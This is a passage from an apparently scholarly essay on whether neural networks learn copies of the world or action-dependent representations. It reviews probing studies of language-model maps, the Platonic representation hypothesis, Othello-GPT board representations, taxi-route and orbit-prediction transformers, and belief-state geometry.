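If a network predicted the next token perfectly but merged those three positions, that would count against the copy view, since the texts determine the exact position. It wouldn't support constructivism, because the demands of prediction would explain the merging without reference to action. A system trained by acting would count against constructivism if it represented the lamp's colour as accurately as the counter's position and used the colour in new tasks.

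Finding the colour with a probe wouldn't be enough on its own. A few leftover details also wouldn't contradict the theorems of Nayebi and of Khetarpal and colleagues, which set only a minimum for what a successful agent must encode.

**Control.** Researchers usually separate the effect of control from the effect of data with a yoked experiment, in which one learner acts, for example by moving a counter, and its partner receives a record of the same moves and results. On the copy view, both should learn the same things. If the learners who acted reliably learned more, that would be evidence against the copy view. If both groups did equally well on a wide range of tests, including predictions about actions that neither had seen, constructivists would have to give up the claim that control matters in itself.

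A learner in control can try whatever it is unsure about, but its partner may be unsure about something else. This confounds the comparison, because well-chosen data could teach more even if the copy view is correct. The experiment therefore needs a third group that controls nothing but receives examples a teacher has chosen to suit each learner. If this group did as well as the learners in control, the advantage would come from the choice of data.

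With neural networks, we can sometimes predict the result without running the experiment. Two networks that start with the same weights, process the same data in the same order and follow the same update rule will end up identical, apart from any random steps in training. So control can make a difference only if it changes the data, the update rule treats a network's own actions differently, or the networks started out different. A constructivist who expects control to matter for networks has to say which of these is responsible.

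**Finding out.** The last question requires a fact that the training text could not contain. Suppose somebody tosses a coin after training ends and, if it lands heads, swaps the two keys that move the counter, so that L now moves it right. Anyone who can see the counter can discover the swap with one press at position 3. But the system has to make that press, detect that the result differs from its prediction, and change what it does next.

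If a text-only model worked out the swap as readily as a model that had learned by acting, that would be evidence against the constructivist view. Lampinen and colleagues' experiment with Chinchilla suggests that a text-only model might do this, although Chinchilla needed help from its prompt. The copy view would be weakened if models that represented the ordinary line accurately kept pressing the wrong key, while models that had experience of acting, but represented the line no better, corrected themselves.

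Even the text-only model would have an action loop during this test, so a constructivist might say that it learned about the keys by acting. That position is reasonable, but a constructivist who takes it gives up the prediction in the table. It would mean that a system can acquire the ability to learn from its own actions by reading about other people's actions.

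## Resemblances between model representations and the world

Most research on the geometry of language models has used places for which physical distance, travel time and association in text roughly agree, unlike the two villages at the gorge. Travel between neighbouring cities is usually quick, and writers tend to mention them together. A match between a network's activations and a map therefore doesn't show which of the three the network has learned.

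### Maps of places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They gave the models 39,585 place names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They trained a linear probe to compute latitude and longitude as weighted sums of these activations. On places left out of its training, the probe reached an R² of 0.91 for the largest model, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The same method gave 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for places within New York City.

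Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that this result could be misleading. The network might have a separate feature for being in each country but nothing that related the countries to each other. The probe could then learn from its training coordinates where France is and put every French town in the middle of it. The map would look reasonable, but its geography would come from the probe. To test this, they retrained the probe repeatedly, each time leaving out every place in one country. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, which would be 0.5 for random guesses. For the largest model, this error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak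 evidence that the network itself represents space, since features for larger regions could produce the same pattern.

In *Muddles about Models*, Marcus accepted the results but objected that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". However, Gurnee and Tegmark had described the map only as an ingredient of a causal model, which makes it at most a state model.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, found a more specific problem by running the same test on static word vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for each word, 300 in this case, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. Much of the gap came from names that don't identify one particular place or person. Static vectors for specific Wikipedia articles matched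 Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on coordinates and the smallest Llama-2 model on years of death.

The language models outperformed the other methods mostly at assigning places to the right country. None of the methods ordered places well within countries, though a model with a map of the world should do better. Shared vocabulary would explain this pattern, because texts about places in the same country use many of the same words for its language and institutions, and those words are little help in locating a place within the country.

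*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that newer models that turn text into vectors arrange places in a recognisable but imperfect spatial order. In one of its datasets, the input named the country as well as the city ("Manhattan, United States"), which reveals roughly where the city is. The paper also examines whether models treat longitude as a loop. A linear scale puts Fiji and Samoa at opposite ends, although they are neighbours in the Pacific, so a probe that predicts longitude well on this scale is matching a flat map more than the globe.

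### Agreement between networks

If networks copy the world, then networks that learn from different kinds of data should end up with similar copies. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that this is already happening. They argued that as networks grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on "a shared statistical model of reality", which they compared to Plato's ideal reality behind the shadows we perceive.

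Huh and colleagues' main evidence compared language models with vision models on images from Wikipedia and their captions. For a photo of a lighthouse, for example, they would list the ten other photos whose activations in the vision model are most similar to it, and the ten other captions whose activations in the language model are most similar to the lighthouse's caption. If three items appear on both lists, the lighthouse scores 0.3. The average over all items is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

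Huh and colleagues explain convergence partly by arguing that fewer representations are good enough when a network has to perform more tasks, so networks that can do more have fewer ways to differ. This argument resembles the theorems of Nayebi and of Richens and colleagues. Constructivists should welcome it, because it makes convergence depend partly on what networks have to do. Huh and colleagues accept that a specialised system might work well with representations "detached from reality".

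Several groups re-examined the evidence in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they represent. On some measures, wider layers look more alike by chance. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the highest-scoring pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, recalculated the scores many times, and counted only agreement beyond what shuffled data usually produced. After this correction, the correlation between agreement and language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common measure of overall geometry, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other but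 not on the distances between them.

The convergence also extends beyond close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found the shortest set of links that would connect all the items in each network, then counted how many links two networks had in common. This agreement also generally rose with model size, even after correction. It shrank when the shared links also had to have similar lengths. Less than 6% of the original score remained at one very strict setting, where a 1% difference in length removed more than 60% of a link's credit. When a 10% difference removed about that much, 35% to 39% of the score remained. More informatively, larger models' advantage faded as the requirement became stricter. If larger networks were converging on a single copy, they should have agreed more on distances too.

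The score also depends on the size of the collection. The original test used 1,024 items, and in a collection that small, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection to 15 million items in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable. So did agreement between vision and language models when each neighbourhood grew in proportion to the collection. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

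A defender of the copy view can accept this, because photographs show a car's pose and captions usually don't. If each network copies what its own data show, different data should produce different copies. Koepke and colleagues instead draw a comparison with the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, and they mention Gibson's view that perception depends on what an animal can do. But their networks differed in the data they received, and neither kind had a body or a set of possible actions. The result is evidence against a single shared copy but doesn't show that the geometry of representations depends on action.

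Even perfect agreement between representations wouldn't show what they are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the Platonic hypothesis lacks a criterion for determining this, and suggests that it may need an analysis of the tasks in which representations play an active part. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a statistical model of reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The second objection seems less serious because Huh and colleagues also specify a table of similarities that different networks could share.

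### How word counts can produce a map

Huh and colleagues derive this table for an idealised world, which consists of separate events. For any two events a and b, the table records how much more often they occur close together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Huh and colleagues prove that certain learning methods make the similarity between two representations equal to the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the things they represent, apart from a constant. If every event has one word and one image, word counts and image counts give the same PMI values, so a language model and a vision model would learn the same similarities.

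Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from nearly the same table but calculate it from text alone. They use it to explain why language models arrange the months in a circle:

1. Count how often each pair of months occurs close together in Wikipedia, and calculate the PMI.
2. The result depends mostly on the gap between the months. January and March have about the same value as April and June. Each row of the table is therefore the row above it, shifted by one place.
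3. Any table like this can be broken down into waves. The strongest two waves rise and fall once a year, a quarter of a year apart.
4. Word-embedding methods, which produce static word vectors, preserve the strongest patterns. They give month m coordinates proportional to cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12), which puts the twelve months on a circle in calendar order.

Years don't repeat, so the same reasoning predicts an open curve for them. For places, it predicts waves that spread across a map, which a linear probe can add together to recover latitude and longitude. Karkada and colleagues assumed that how often two of the 48 contiguous US states are mentioned together depends only on the distance between them. The patterns they predicted were close to those in a real language model. A linear probe could therefore recover a map simply because writers tend to mention nearby places together.

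Another experiment by Karkada and colleagues suggests that this explanation of the map still depends on the world. They deleted all the co-occurrences between months from the table, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The deleted information was also present in the counts for words such as "ski", which occurs more often near "December" than near "August". They attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects many words at once. The time of year is a feature of the world, and people write about skiing near the word "December" because of the snow. The seasons therefore help to explain the word counts that produce the circle in a network.

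The Platonic account and the co-occurrence account therefore share most of their mathematics, but they make different predictions where patterns in text don't match the world. If writers keep mentioning a village together with a distant port of the same name, the co-occurrence counts will pull their representations together, even though the places are far apart. A language model can partly correct for this because it reads words in context. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the arrangement of the months' representations became more circular from layer to layer. Context might separate the village from the port in the same way.

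None of these experiments tests whether geometry follows the available actions, because none of the networks learned by travelling.

### Whether a copy of the text is a copy of the world

A network could have a copy of the world even if it learned only from text. Similarly, a cartographer who traces an old map of a city without ever going there still produces a map of the city. If the old map shows a bridge that has since collapsed, the tracing is wrong about the city, even though it copies the old map perfectly.

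But if a museum had ordered the tracing as a record of the old map, leaving out the bridge would be the error. The sheet resembles both the city and the old map, so resemblance can't determine which of them it represents, though the use people intend for it can. Bickhard objected to the toy car in the maze on similar grounds, because the shape of the groove didn't determine where the car was supposed to go.

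A language model's internal map is in the same position as the tracing, because it resembles both the world and the statistics of text. To find out which of the two it represents, we have to ask what the network uses it for.

### Correspondences that a system exploits

Some philosophers, including Nicholas Shea and Paweł Gładziejewski, hold that a structural correspondence can give an internal state its content, but only if the system exploits it. Gładziejewski calls for a "two-factor theory", in which neither guiding action nor correspondence is enough for representation on its own. This position takes a condition from each side of the older debate. The internal structure has to match something, as on the copy view, and the match has to explain why the system succeeds.

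*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this idea to language models. The standard example of the idea comes from rats. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus are each most active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places excite each other strongly. The connections between cells therefore preserve relations between places. On some models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find a short path to a goal. If that's right, the rat gets to its food because the connections match the layout of its surroundings.

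Williams divides exploitation into two conditions. The first, causal sensitivity, requires the relations inside the system to affect its processing. Shea's counterexample is a brain in which slight differences of colour between neurons happen to match some pattern in the environment. No process in the brain responds to those colours, so they represent nothing. The second condition, success relevance, requires the match to help explain why the system succeeds. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might affect its processing and also match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this match would fail the second condition because the asteroids have nothing to do with why the frog catches flies.

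There is some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. In an experiment Williams describes, Merullo and colleagues found that some models name the capital of Poland by adding a particular vector to their activations. When they added the same vector while a model was processing "China", its prediction moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this mechanism is only part of how the models name capitals. Still, the result suggests that they use a relation between activations, as the first condition requires.

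Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence is weaker in this respect. They switched off single neurons whose activity followed location and looked for words the model then predicted worse. For one neuron, these included "Europe" after a phrase about one of the oldest cities. The neuron affects the model's predictions, but a neuron that only marked places as European would have the same effect. To show that a network uses a map, researchers would need to show that it responds to distances or directions between places.

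### What counts as success for a language model

Success relevance is harder to establish because it's unclear what a language model is supposed to succeed at. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but the news hasn't spread, so most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model that answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

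The "vector grounding problem" is Mollo and Millière's name for the question of how a network's vectors could be about anything outside the network. Williams follows Shea in looking for the answer in a system's history, much as Millikan does for animals. Training rewarded a text-only model for probable text, whether or not it was true, so success for such a model means predicting text. Williams agrees with Mollo and Millière that training on human preferences can change this, because people rate answers partly on whether they are true.

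However, they approach the problem mainly through information, while Williams relies on structure. An internal state carries information about coconuts if it varies with whether coconuts are present. Williams points out that a text-only model would struggle to meet this condition, because people often write about coconuts when there are none around. A structural account depends on whether a pattern of relations matches, so it doesn't need each word to coincide with its object.

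The Kraków example shows a weakness in the appeal to human ratings. A rater who missed the news would also reward "Warsaw", since raters reward what they believe, which may be false. Some other kinds of training are tied more closely to the facts. When K2-Horizon's specialists learned to write code in a sandbox, a program that crashed was a failure whatever anyone believed about it. On this account, an action loop matters to content because it can make success depend on what happens.

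Relying on history also raises the problem Bickhard illustrated with the two lions. Two networks with identical weights could represent different things if only one had been through preference training.

Williams leaves open the possibility that text-only models can represent more than text. A model could use facts about the world as an intermediate step in predicting what people write. For example, to imitate someone who is bad at geography, it might retrieve a country's correct capital and then change the answer. Or it might go directly from the country's name to the words that usually follow, without representing any fact about capitals.

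Williams proposes using cases in which text and truth diverge to tell these possibilities apart. For example, writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could edit a network's activations to better fit the true pairs of countries and capitals, then separately edit them to fit the pairs most common in text. If the first edit improved a text-only model's predictions of text more than the second, this would be evidence that the model exploits a correspondence with the world.

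Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 that comes fairly close. They used a probe to find the directions in two models' activations that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then moved each city's activations away from its true coordinates or towards them. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and moving them closer helped slightly. Williams objects that the models had no preference training, so Chen and colleagues should have measured success by the probability of the text instead of its truth. Williams also objects that they didn't compare their edits with edits that fitted word statistics. The second objection is more serious, because the true country is usually also the most probable next word.

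### Models of appropriate text

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant asks what a whole language model represents to its users. Ruyant treats it like a scientific model or a city map, which people use to learn about something else, and considers three ways to determine what that something is. Resemblance is too strict a test, because an inaccurate map of Lisbon is still a map of Lisbon. Relying on the user's intentions is too permissive, since trying to get around Brussels with that map doesn't make it a map of Brussels. Norms of appropriate use, which come from makers, institutions or established practice, avoid both problems.

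Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers construct. The makers remove duplicated paragraphs and texts with blacklisted words, and filter out writing that is too unlike trusted sources such as Wikipedia. They then use fine-tuning to favour the kind of answer they want. The resulting class differs from language as people use it, and most of its texts are imaginary. On this view, a person who talks to a chatbot is taking part in a fiction.

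This could be true of the whole model even if some of its internal states are about the world. A flight simulator represents what a pilot would see from a cockpit, but it may contain a table of mountain heights to get the view right. Similarly, a network might use internal states about Polish cities to produce appropriate text about Poland. Williams's experiment would test whether it does.

Ruyant's account fits chatbots better than agents. Ruyant accepts that a model's fictions can have real effects when people adopt them, but an agent's command to delete a file takes effect without anyone adopting it. The command is appropriate only if it deletes the right file, so the norms for its use concern the files on the computer as well as the text.

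### An unused map and an ignored structure

Suppose a surveyor drew an accurate map of a remote valley, left it in a drawer, and died, and nobody has ever used it. The map matches the valley, but nobody knows anything from it until someone reads it, so the copy view has to add a reader to the match.

The unused map also seems to be a problem for the exploitation account, since there is no success to explain. Yet it is a map of the valley, whereas a crack in the wall with the same shape is not. Ruyant's norms can explain the difference, because surveyors and their readers share a practice for interpreting maps but not cracks. Shea could appeal to history, since people keep making maps because maps have helped travellers. Both explanations depend on how people use maps in general, even though nobody has used this one.

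A structure that a network doesn't use is more like the crack. Suppose a probe can recover the altitude of cities from a language model's activations, but editing those activations never changes the model's predictions. The information might be there only because texts about mountain towns share words like "ski". Nobody put it there to be read, and training didn't preserve it for any effect it had. On the exploitation account, the network doesn't represent altitude, however accurate the probe is. The same is true of the board positions that Balogh and Jelasity decoded from the last layer of their chess models, to the extent that those positions played no part in choosing moves.

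It's hard to show that a network doesn't use a structure it represents. An edit can miss the direction that the network uses, and researchers can try only some prompts. A model might not use altitude to answer which country a city is in, but rely on it to answer where water boils at a lower temperature. A fair test therefore has to include questions whose answers depend on the structure. For the villages at the gorge, researchers could ask how long it would take to fly between them and how long to drive, then move the villages' activations closer together and see which answer changes.

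## Which differences in the world a sequence model keeps

Board games let researchers count the differences a network keeps, because they know the true state exactly and much of it has no effect on which moves are legal next. Most of this work uses Othello. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows directly which squares are full, but you have to follow every flip since the start of the game to work out who owns them.

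### A board that researchers can read and edit

Li and colleagues trained two versions of Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models). One learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, the other from about 112,000 championship games. The first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93% for an untrained network. They also trained a network on games that excluded one of the four possible opening moves. It chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so memorising games can't explain its success.

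A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty got more than 20% of squares wrong, while a probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* cautions that a nonlinear probe might be working out the board by itself. But the same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, hardly better than a linear one, so its accuracy on the trained network must depend partly on what the network learned.

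To test whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each missing or extra move as an error. The edited network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, with an average of 0.06 errors.

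These edits also showed which squares each prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, predictions depended mostly on the squares that made the move legal. The championship network had to predict experts' moves in the same game, and its predictions also depended on many other squares, presumably because experts choose moves for reasons that involve the whole board.

### Squares that are "mine" or "yours"

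The linear probes did badly because they were trained to classify discs by the wrong property, their color. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead tested whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right about 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for black, white or empty. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves. They take this as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white seem like the natural categories to a person looking at the board.

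Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, retested the released network to find out how much of this depends on flips. Knowing which player placed each disc, and ignoring every flip, is enough to classify 80% of squares correctly. Garg's linear probe for black and white scored 74%, so it provides no evidence that the network follows flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99%, which covers 92% of the gap between the no-flip score and a perfect one. The evidence for a board inside the network is therefore stronger than it was in 2022, but only for a board coded as "mine" and "yours".

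Prediction explains the relative form at least as well as constructivism does. A constructivist might point out that this form describes the board from the position of somebody about to act, a little like the infant judgments Piaget described, which are about what one can do with an object. But it also makes prediction simpler, because the rule that a legal move traps your discs between mine covers both players. In terms of black and white, the network would need two versions of the rule and a record of whose turn it is.

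The "me" in this code is whichever player in the recorded game is about to move, so it refers to Black at one token and White at the next, never to the network. The content is organised around possible actions, but they are the players' actions, and the network learned this content without acting.

A network that had learned by playing White could provide a better test. If "mine" still referred to the white discs when the network predicted Black's replies, the code would represent the network's own role in the game. If "mine" still switched between black and white at every token, the network would probably use the code only because it makes prediction easier.

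Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game onwards, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board did, so the network's representation of the board doesn't fully explain its moves. Later in the game, fewer squares are empty and each empty one is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler cues may be enough. Editing the representation still changed the moves late in the game, which suggests that the network combines the board with shortcuts.

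The board that the probes read out also becomes less accurate towards the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues leave open whether this is because the network no longer needs it or because so many flips are hard to track. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves grows, reaching 7.1% by move 58. So the shortcuts, if that's what they are, don't fully make up for the less accurate board.

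### What a network generalises from

A network might represent the board and use it to predict moves without relying on it to learn anything else. Vafa and colleagues designed the inductive bias probe to test this. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some patterns over others when a few examples are consistent with many. For a world with a limited number of states and yes-or-no answers, the test works like this:

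1. Train a network to predict the next token in sequences from the world, such as moves along a line.
2. Toss a coin for each state of the world to give it the label 0 or 1.
3. Pick 100 sequences and label each one according to the state it ends in.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these 100 examples, then have it label new sequences.
5. Repeat this 100 times with new coin tosses, starting from the original network each time.
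6. Compare the answers for pairs of new sequences.

A network that generalises from the state should always give the same label to two sequences that end in the same state, while its labels for sequences that end in different states should agree only by chance. A network needs to pass both parts of the test, because one that labelled every sequence 0 would pass the first without distinguishing any states. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

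Vafa and colleagues compared pretrained transformers with randomly initialized ones on the same small tasks. One world was a line of five positions, very similar to the counter's, and the other was Othello.

| | Same state, treated alike | Different states, told apart |
|---|---|---|
| Line, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 |
| Line, pretrained | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello, untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Othello, pretrained | 0.703 | 0.624 |

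On the line, pretraining made the transformer better at treating same-state sequences alike, though the score stayed below one half. In Othello, pretraining made no difference to that score and clearly lowered the other score. Yet both pretrained transformers almost always predicted legal tokens. The type of network matters too. An LSTM, an older design that passes a running summary from each token to the next, scored 0.782 and 0.921 on the line. A transformer can look back at all the moves, so it has less need for an up-to-date summary. The LSTM had no such advantage in Othello.

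The Othello scores are limited evidence because the test used only the first ten moves, in sequences that were rearrangements of one another. This design prevented networks from succeeding just by checking which squares were full, but it left out the longer games in which flips accumulate.

The test for different states is also severe. Coin tosses set the labels, so the ideal learner infers nothing about a board's label from that of another board that differs by one disc. A sensible learner might well guess that such similar boards have the same label, and would lose points for it.

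Pretraining also helped a lot when the new tasks came with more information. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks on games labelled after every move with whether black or white had more discs. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, and the one without pretraining 75.4%. So pretraining gave the network usable information about the board, even though it didn't generalise from the board when it had only 100 labels.

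### Different boards with the same legal moves

If these networks don't generalise from the complete board, they may generalise from the part that determines which moves are legal. *MetaOthello* (2026), a framework for creating variants of the game, separates validation rules, which give the legal moves on a board, from update rules, which give the next board after a move. Next-token coarsening, which groups the three middle positions of the line together, would also merge any two boards that allow the same moves, even if the update rule then leads to different games.

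To look for it, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks of another type, Mamba, to output the whole Othello board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the board they predicted frequently matched those on the true one. Vafa and colleagues described the networks as recovering "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

They then split the score for telling states apart by whether the two states had the same legal moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.458 on pairs of boards that did and 0.625 on pairs that didn't. On the line, the scores were 0.626 and 0.710. The gap was statistically significant for every type of network they tested.

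This is evidence of a bias towards the coarser grouping, but the networks haven't merged everything they could. A network that treated positions 2, 3 and 4 as identical would score zero on pairs of them, but the transformer scored 0.626. Some of the gap may have another cause, since boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways.

The grouping should change if the network must predict something else. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) analyses networks that predict two tokens ahead. In its simplest example, state A can lead to C or D, and both lead to E. When the network learns to predict E from two steps away, the correction passes through both C and D and strengthens the links from A to each. This draws together states that share a future, which predicting a single token needn't do.

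### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues applied another version of their test to planetary motion. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of coordinates, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to output the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

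A program then searched for a simple formula that matched the network's answers. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, all wrong, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When a simple method used the true physical state instead of the network's representation, the same search found Newton's law every time.

The result shows that a network can predict orbits very well without generalising from forces. This shouldn't be too surprising, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. But the result doesn't show that transformers can't represent forces.

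Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded the coordinates. Each axis was divided into 7,000 bins and every bin had its own token, so the network started with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from the token representations with an R² of only 0.86. Such a poor map of space would make it hard for the network to compute distances, let alone forces.

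Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The probe results then depended on how many earlier positions the network could use. With 100, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With two, they recovered the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the dimensions less well (about 0.9).

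A little physics explains why. For a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network has to compute the acceleration in some form to predict a third position from only two. If it is given 100 positions, it can instead fit a curve to them and extend it, which was also more accurate in these experiments.

The planets obeyed the same law in both cases. Only the information available for the prediction changed, and the network's internal quantities changed with it. This raises the same problem for the copy view as the villages at the gorge did, because the ellipse and the force are both facts about the world. But Liu and colleagues used probes and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether their two-position network would generalise from forces to a new task.

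### Taxi routes and detours

A network can also appear to have a map until something forces it off its usual route. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers on directions for journeys through a version of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence gave a start and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" or "east". They built one set of journeys from shortest paths and another from random walks.

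The network trained on shortest paths did very well at first. It almost always produced a possible next turn, a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, and 97% of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest available.

Vafa and colleagues then compared pairs of journeys that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The same continuations are possible from there however the taxi arrived, but the network scored only 0.10 out of 1 on treating such journeys alike. The network trained on random walks did better on this test, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes still contained streets in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate produced a much more accurate map, so occasional mistakes can't explain the strange streets.

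To see whether this mattered in practice, they sometimes replaced the network's turn with another legal one from which it could still reach the destination. The table shows the share of journeys that the networks still completed with legal turns.

| Turns replaced at random | None | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Trained on shortest paths with varied street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
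| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The random-walk network was trained on far more data than the first network, 4.7 billion tokens against 120 million. But the network in the middle row, which was as large as the random-walk network and trained on 1.7 billion tokens, handled detours no better than the first. The variety of journeys therefore seems to matter more than their number, since journeys that always follow the best route rarely show how to get back to it.

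Othello-GPT showed the same pattern. The version trained on random games passed these tests and kept playing almost perfectly after its moves were replaced, while the version trained on championship games failed immediately. This comparison is less controlled because the random version was trained on nearly 180 times as many games.

The shortest-path network comes close to pursuing goals, since every journey has a destination. But it can reach those destinations only from places its own routes would have taken it, and it fails after a few wrong turns. Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents with many goals therefore doesn't cover it.

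The random-walk network became far more reliable just from training on records of random walks, though it still scored only 0.50 on treating equivalent journeys alike. Constructivists might say that a random walk resembles the exploration through which a child gets to know a place, but the network did no exploring itself.

### Belief states

The network that needs only the next token is somewhat simplified, because a sequence model has to keep predicting. *Belief states* describe precisely what it should remember to do this. Suppose you start reading a record of the counter's moves partway through and consider all five positions equally likely. If the next token is L, the counter can't have been at position 1, where L is illegal. It is somewhat more likely to have been at position 5, where L is one of two legal tokens, than at positions 2, 3 or 4, where it is one of three.

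Bayes' rule now gives positions 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 2/9 each and position 4 a probability of 3/9. Those probabilities are your belief state, and each new token changes them. You need all four, because they determine how your predictions should change after later tokens. But if two histories lead to the same belief state, you can forget which one you read.

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that trained transformers contain these belief states. When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. For one such process, called Mess3, the points that an ideal predictor reaches form a fractal. A linear projection of the network's final activations closely reproduced this fractal. This is stronger evidence than a single high probe score, because the theory predicted an unusual shape in advance.

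*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) found a different fractal partway through the network, and only the final layer's arrangement matches the true belief states. Instead of updating one state after another, the network uses attention, which lets a transformer draw on earlier tokens, to add up contributions that fade with distance.

A belief state contains only what the text so far reveals about the aspects of the hidden state that affect the text to come, so it still isn't a copy of the world.

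*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to systems that act. The update then depends on both the action x and the resulting observation y:

new belief = T(y|x) × old belief, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

T(y|x) is a table of how likely each hidden state is to produce y and lead to each of the other states, given x. The paper calls the resulting geometry "a sort of universal Platonic representation of the agent's state of mind". But on this theory, two agents in the same place could need different belief states if they could take different actions, because different facts about the place would affect what they observed. That is quite close to what Bickhard means by anticipation, although the theory doesn't require the agent to have learned by acting.

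### Too much history and too little world

Next-token prediction explains a good deal of this evidence. When the training games or the length of the available history changed, networks kept or used different distinctions, even though the rules of the world stayed the same. A defender of the copy view can again reply that different data contain different information about the world. This reply explains the taxi results fairly well, since shortest paths contain little information about how to recover from a wrong turn. It explains the Othello results less well, because every list of moves determines the complete board, yet a pretrained network still did worse than an untrained one at telling boards apart.

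These networks also make the opposite error. They treat two histories differently when both lead to the same state, so they keep more than predicting the next token requires. For example, a network's predictions depend on the route a taxi took to a corner, even though that route no longer matters to any street ahead. The network has kept a trace of the text that would be absent from an ideal predictor, from a system that kept only what affected the results of its actions, and from a copy of the world's current state.

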